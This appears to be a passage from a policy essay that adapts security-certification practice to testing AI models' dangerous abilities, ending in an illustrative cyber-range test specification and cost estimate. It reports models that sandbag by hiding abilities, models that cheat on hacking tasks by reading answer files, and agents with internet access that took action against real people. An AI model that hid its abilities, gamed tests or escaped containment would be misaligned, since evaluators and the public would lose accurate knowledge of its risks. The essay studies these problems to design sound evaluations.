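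Developers can partly separate dangerous abilities from useful ones if they plan for it before training. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that the model matched stronger ones on many practical tasks but was weaker at cyberattacks and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training. Removing an ability after training is riskier. Taylor and colleagues warn that a shallow attempt to make a model "unlearn" an ability may only hide it, accidentally creating a sandbagging model.

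A retest after unlearning should therefore include an attempt to restore the ability. Suppose a model's score on a set of laboratory-planning tasks falls from 60% to 15% after unlearning. If training on ten demonstrations then raises it to 55%, the developer has hidden the ability without removing it. If the score stays near 15% after serious fine-tuning, the ability is more likely to have been removed.

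Some security flaws also can't be repaired. According to Weissman, these flaws lower the product's grade, and the organisation using the product can show in a risk analysis how other measures will counter them. This is a better model for AI than repair and retest, because the finding stays on the record and those measures get their own test.

Elicitation reports would then give separate results for the unguarded model and for its safeguards. Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires developers to test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and to consider how likely the safeguards' effectiveness is to change. Developers would repeat the safeguard test after every change to the filters, but could not substitute a good result for the unguarded model's result.

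### Gains after release

An unchanged program does not acquire new functions, but people can learn to get more out of a model whose weights stay the same. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that people apply after the initial training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of these brought large gains at little cost.

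Fine-tuning has typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is under $1 million, which is roughly the budget of the ten-person professional group in the Code's definition of outside threats. Testing the model at release could therefore understate what such a group could do with it a year later.

Security certifiers have a similar problem, because attackers improve while the product stays the same. *Certificate validity* (2021), a procedure from the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), states that a certificate is technically valid only when it is issued, since nobody can predict new attack methods. Certificates once had no expiry date, but since June 2019 they have normally lasted five years. The board describes this period as administrative, because it determines how long a product stays on the official list rather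 than how long it stays secure. A successful re-assessment against current attacks extends the certificate for another five years.

Under the EU's scheme, events can also trigger a new assessment. The European Commission distinguishes minor changes to a product, which do not weaken the certificate's claim, from major ones, which may weaken it and require a new evaluation. Several minor changes can together count as major. An unchanged product may need re-assessment because attackers have improved. If the product fails re-assessment, the certification body withdraws the certificate, though it may issue another with a different scope. The holder can also request a review, according to the scheme's rules as reproduced by Lexaris, for example when the certificate has less than nine months left.

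The Code already has similar triggers for AI models. Developers must update their report on a model, and the risk assessment behind it, if the model's abilities change through further training, new tools or more computing time when it runs. They must also do so after a serious incident or a material improvement in evaluation methods. If the developer itself changes the model, it must finish the update before customers get the new version.

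For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. One exception applies when the model's abilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the previous report. But a developer can learn whether outsiders could now get more out of a model only by testing it again with newer methods, so a developer that did no testing could sincerely report that it knew of no change.

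Many of the Code's triggers also depend on the word "materially", which two auditors could read differently. The next table gives more exact versions, with numbers meant only as starting points.

| Trigger | Existing rule | Version that an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five years for a certificate; six months for a report under the Code, with exceptions | Every result expires after six months unless a retest with current methods confirms it |
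| Change to the model | New evaluation after a major change | The weights change, the developer adds a tool, or the token limit more than doubles |
| Several small changes | They can together count as a major change | The score on a short test is five points above that of the last fully tested version |
| Better methods | Re-assessment when attackers improve | A published method raises the score of any comparable model by ten points |
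| Incident | Serious incidents and near misses under the Code | The developer reports a serious incident involving the same ability |

Comparing each version with the last fully tested one keeps small changes from adding up unnoticed. If five updates each raised the score by two points and the developer compared each version only with the one before, no update would trigger a retest, even though the score would have risen ten points in total.

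With a frozen copy of a model, evaluators can retest the original weights on the original tasks using newer methods, and any rise in scores beyond chance variation comes from the methods. Over several years, a regulator could learn how much scores usually rise in the six months after release and use that figure to set the safety margin for new models.

Expiry dates on test results work less well for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies after a failed retest. Before releasing such a model, the developer has to allow for later gains in elicitation by leaving a larger margin and having evaluators assume a patient attacker.

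### Lists that go out of date

Security testers can draw on long catalogues of known flaws and attacks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) urges AI testers to learn from them and recommends frameworks such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. With such a list, teams don't have to rediscover the obvious methods, and an auditor can see which ones a team left out.

In the 1970s, researchers hoped to catalogue security flaws as patterns that automatic tools could search for. According to Weissman, this proved impractical because computers, operating systems and programming languages differed too much, and many patterns occurred in only one system. He expected better results once the industry settled on a few standard systems.

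Language models may be at a similar stage. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions chosen to bring out one model's awareness of tests could do little better than chance on another. They therefore standardized the method of choosing questions rather than the questions. For each model, they tried every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20 (21,699 combinations in all) on a fifth of the records and kept the one that worked best. On the remaining records, the chosen questions generally did as well as or better than a fixed set from earlier research.

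An elicitation rule could do the same by requiring evaluators to try at least 20 prompts on the practice tasks and use the best five in the final test. This rule would last longer than a list of five set prompts, which will be out of date within months and may never have suited the model. An auditor could check either rule just as easily. The 20 prompts still have to be good, so evaluators would need to draw some of them from recent work.

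New methods also appear after a list is written. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) describes a way to recover a suppressed ability by switching off selected attention heads, the components that a model uses to relate different parts of a text. The method recovered more of the ability than existing methods and left honest performance largely intact. A team could have followed a compulsory list from October exactly without trying it.

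The EU's certification scheme keeps such material in numbered documents, listed in an annex to the regulation. The Commission's amendment of December 2025 updated several of them, including the document on rating attacks on smartcards. New versions normally apply only to certifications that start after the change takes effect, so those already under way don't have to restart. AI regulators could copy the numbered versions and the transition rule. But every change to the annex requires a new regulation, which would be too slow for elicitation methods. The AI Office could update a list in its own guidance more quickly, and the rule would require evaluators to use the version current on the first day of the test. The list should only be a minimum, and evaluators should have time left to try their own ideas.

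### Which devices survive

The table ranks the main devices from security testing by how well they withstand all five objections.

| Rank | Device | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coverage record | Survives | It stays accurate as methods change, and shows later readers which methods nobody had tried |
| 2 | Written terms of access | Survives | They can guarantee the fine-tuning access needed to recover a hidden ability |
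| 3 | Supervision and full reports | Survives | An observer can ask for a newer method during the test, and a report can carry an expiry date |
| 4 | Description of the attacker | Survives if dated | An upper limit means little without a named attacker, but attackers gain better tools |
| 5 | Tester qualifications | Partly survives | A practical exam can change with the methods, while years of experience may reflect old ones |
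| 6 | Stopping rules | Partly survives | A model that hides an ability produces a perfect plateau, so the rule should apply only after fine-tuning on similar tasks |
| 7 | Effort floors | Partly survives | They rule out careless tests, but 160 hours without training exposed only one of two sandbagging models |
| 8 | Repair and retest | Fails for abilities | It works for filters and other safeguards, but the ability usually remains |
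| 9 | Fixed list of techniques | Fails | It goes out of date within months and may not suit the model |
| 10 | Pass without an expiry date | Fails | Better tools and training can overturn the result while the weights stay the same |

The order of the middle ranks is debatable. Effort floors would move up if a rule specified what the hours had to include, such as fine-tuning on demonstrations of the tested task. Stopping rules would move down if researchers found models whose abilities stayed hidden even after such training, because a score that stopped rising would then be very weak evidence of what the model could do.

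## A worked specification for one elicitation test

A regulator could combine the surviving devices in the specification for a single test. The specification below is illustrative, and no regulator has adopted it. The test checks whether a new model can carry out a multi-step cyberattack by itself in a "cyber range", a practice network of virtual machines with no connection to the outside world.

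The invented model comes from a smaller developer, because the strongest models would finish this test too quickly for most clauses to matter. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a better-defended practice network called Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

### The nine clauses

| Clause | Wording | Borrowed from | Record an auditor would ask for |
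|---|---|---|---|
| Target and access | The developer supplies the release version and a version without safeguards, and changes neither during the test. Evaluators may fine-tune both. The target network has 20 machines in four segments and a 30-step attack route. The model starts inside it without a password. Evaluators develop their methods on a different network. | PTES (scope); Weissman (frozen copy) | Fingerprints of the weights on the first and last day; access contract; network plans |
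| Prohibited actions | The model may not reach any system outside the two networks. A successful outside connection halts every run with the same set-up. A person watches the alerts whenever the model is running. | Scarfone and colleagues' rules-of-engagement template | Signed permission; network logs; watch rota |
| Team | Two elicitation engineers and one penetration tester, none of whom answers to the managers who decide on the release. One engineer has restored a password-locked model to within five points of its full score. | DORA's technical standard | CVs; exam result; names in the technique log |
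| Effort floor | 60 person-days of technical work over at least 20 business days, including a fine-tuning run on demonstrations of similar attacks; then 60 final runs without safeguards, each of up to 100 million tokens. | France's CSPN (person-days); DORA (calendar time) | Time sheets; dated code changes; server logs |
| Stopping rule | The test ends as soon as the model completes the whole attack once and a reviewer confirms it. Otherwise, the team meets the effort floor and continues until three successive changes (to prompts, tools and training) have together added fewer than two steps to the average of 50 practice runs. The limit is 90 person-days. | Weissman's events that complete a test; stopping rules for fuzzing | Dated test plan; score after each change |
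| Attacker level | A criminal group that adapts published methods and builds its own tools. It has one month, $10,000 for computing and up to 1,000 training examples. Evaluators have at least as much of each. | Common Criteria (attack potential) | Risk scenario; invoices; training data |
| Technique log | One entry for each suspected obstacle, with a priority set in advance, the work done and the result. A named engineer reads every successful run, and 50 failed runs after each major change. | Weissman's flaw sheets; OSSTMM's list of incomplete tasks | The log, compared with server records; the reader's notes |
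| Report | The first page gives the score, the person-days, the computing cost and the access. It also gives the average at 25, 50 and 100 million tokens. The team submits the full report within four weeks. | PTES (summary and technical report); DORA (deadline) | Dated drafts; the observer's weekly notes |
| Retest trigger | The result expires after six months. A new version needs a full retest if its average over 50 runs is at least two steps higher. | The EU's Common Criteria scheme | Version history; results of the short test |

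### Where the numbers come from

Every number in the table is a choice, though several follow published tests. The network resembles The Last Ones, a simulated company network with four segments and about 20 machines, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on that network that would take a human about 20 hours.

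The AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview ten runs of 100 million tokens each. The model completed the attack in three, and its average was still rising at the token limit, so 100 million is not a natural maximum. In the institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The report clause therefore requires the average at three budgets.

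The final test has 60 runs instead of ten because, if every run failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's success rate would be 4.9% rather than 26%.

The two-step limits allow for random variation between runs. If individual runs typically vary by about five steps, the average of 50 runs will typically be off by 0.7 steps, and the difference between two such averages by about one step.

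One complete attack is enough to end the test because the criminal group can afford many attempts. The AI Security Institute estimates that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, $10,000 buys 117 runs. Even if the model succeeds in only one of every 60 runs, the group can expect about two successes.

A reviewer has to confirm the success because models often cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. A closed network prevents web searches, but models also read answer files from the test's infrastructure. Explicit warnings reduced cheating overall but shifted some of it from web searches to that infrastructure.

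A success can also come from a mistake in the network. Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that a configuration error on Zero Energy let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will test models starting outside the network separately from models starting inside it. The first clause therefore states where the model starts.

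The ban on outside connections responds to an incident in the AI Security Institute's tests. The institute had given agents internet access, as an attacker would, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the end of September 2026, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

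The retest clause applies even if the developer keeps the model's name. The AI Security Institute found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, up from three for the earlier version. It also completed a second network that no model had finished before. With ten runs per version, the rise from three to six could be luck, so the clause compares averages over 50 runs.

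### Auditing two invented reports

Suppose two teams test the same model and each submits a report:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 63 person-days over 21 business days | 38 person-days over 13 business days |
| Main tool | A command line that shows the model only the last few pages of text | A command line with saved notes, common attack programs and a planning step |
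| Fine-tuning runs | 1 | 2 |
| Gain from the last three changes | 0.8 steps | 0.6 steps |
| Average in the final runs | 9 of 30 steps | 21 of 30 steps |
| Complete attacks | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Verdict | Passes all nine clauses | Fails the effort floor |

Team A's agent kept losing passwords it had found because they dropped out of its context window. The team recorded "forgets passwords" as an obstacle. It told the model to be more careful, added a better network scanner and fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples. None of this helped much because the agent still lost the passwords. The score stopped rising, and the team stopped work.

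An auditor who had only report A would have little reason to object. Team A had the right people, worked long enough and tried all three kinds of change. The attacker clause describes a group that builds its own tools, and Team A had built one, but the clause does not specify how good the tool must be.

Team B saved the agent's notes on the second day and made most of its improvement in the first week. Its log lists the later changes it tried, which added almost nothing. To pass, it would have to do another 22 person-days of work. The specification therefore accepts the result that badly underestimates the model and rejects Team B's better one.

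Team A's mistake is realistic. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested how well 18 models could break into a corporate network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached the end. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the model ranked 15th matched the leader when the firm gave it a harness, which is software that organises an attack and gives the model tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk.

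Short tests can also be conclusive. Constantin reports that the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, after spending five months designing, building and securing the network. Despite its 12 successes, this test would have failed an effort floor of 20 business days that counted only time with the model. The stopping rule therefore waives the floor after a confirmed success.

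For a test that finds no complete attack, the regulator could add a tenth clause:

> A second team receives the first team's log and ten person-days. If the second team raises the average by more than three steps, the first result does not count. Otherwise, the regulator may accept a test that used as little as half the effort floor.

Suppose the second team gives Team A's agent a file for notes and the average rises from 9 steps to 18, so report A fails. Starting from Team B's methods, the second team raises the average only from 21 steps to 21.4, so the regulator can accept report B. The floor still applies by default, to keep a developer from stopping after three days and declaring a plateau.

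The second team could miss the same things as the first, so its failure is not proof. A cheaper check is to run an older model with the first team's tool. If that model completed an average of 15 steps on the same network in earlier tests but completes only 6 with this tool, the tool is probably weak. Twenty such runs would cost about $1,700 at $85 each. However, a tool that suits the older model may still limit the new one's performance.

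### What the test would cost

The estimate assumes that each person costs $800 a day, that 20 copies of the network run at once, and that the average run lasts 20 hours. On Zero Energy, Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for its predecessor.

The team needs 400 runs: 120 to try 12 techniques ten times each, 200 for four 50-run averages, 60 for the final test and 20 to test the release version. With 20 copies, the runs take 400 hours, or almost 17 days without a break.

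| Item | Arithmetic | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 60 person-days × $800 | $48,000 |
| Allowance for delays (20%, as PTES recommends) | 12 person-days × $800 | $9,600 |
| Report and administration | 10 person-days × $800 | $8,000 |
| Live watch | 400 hours = 50 shifts × $800 | $40,000 |
| Model runs | 400 × $85 | $34,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 runs × $3,000 (assumed) | $6,000 |
| Virtual machines | 20 copies × 20 machines × 400 hours × $0.10 (assumed) | $16,000 |
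| Two ready-made networks | $10,000 each (assumed) | $20,000 |
| Total | | $181,600 |

The second team would add $8,000 for staff, $4,250 for 50 runs, and $7,000 for monitoring and hosting those runs. The extra $19,250 is about a tenth of the total, which is cheap for the clause that revealed report A's shortcomings.

The test's cost depends heavily on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $230 per 100 million tokens. At that rate, the 400 runs would cost $92,000 and the total would rise to $239,600. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest downloadable model in the AI Security Institute's comparison, a run would cost $1.19 and all 400 would cost less than $500.

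A run of 100 million tokens on Mythos 5 would probably cost much less than the list price suggests. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* gives Anthropic's price as $10 per million input tokens, which would put the run at at least $1,000. But an agent rereads the same text at every step, and providers usually charge less for repeated text.

The day rate is the least certain assumption because engineers who can do this work are scarce. If all staff cost $1,600 a day, the total would be $287,200.

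### Clauses that a small evaluator could not afford

A secret, purpose-built network is the least affordable requirement. Building one would cost $320,000 at the same day rate if it took four engineers five months, as long as Zero Energy took (4 × 100 days × $800). The specification therefore allows ready-made networks. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers dozens for hire, as well as custom ones. But a developer could hire the same network and train its model on it, so the evaluators should at least keep their choice secret until the test begins.

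The live watch is also hard for a firm of four or five people, because somebody has to be awake all night. If the team ran the model only during an eight-hour working day, the 400 hours would take 50 working days and the test would miss its schedule. Automatic alerts could wake an engineer instead, but an escaped agent might act for several minutes before anyone responded.

A small evaluator would struggle to support a stronger negative claim, too. It would need about 350 consecutive failures to show with 95% confidence that a success would cost the criminals more than $10,000 on average. The additional 290 runs would cost $24,650, plus $40,600 for the watch and the machines. A large developer could easily pay this, and a regulator might reasonably require the extra runs for a model that came close to completing the attack.

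The six-month expiry makes testing a recurring expense. If a retest took 15 person-days and 50 runs, it would cost $23,250, made up of $12,000 for staff, $4,250 for the runs and $7,000 for the watch and machines. Retesting ten models twice a year would cost $465,000, so developers would have to pay for this in advance.

A public institute could lend its networks to small evaluators and watch several tests at once. That would cut the original estimate by up to $76,000, to about $106,000. The evaluator would still have to write the technique log and the statement of effort, but a team that records its work as it goes can produce both for a few days' pay.
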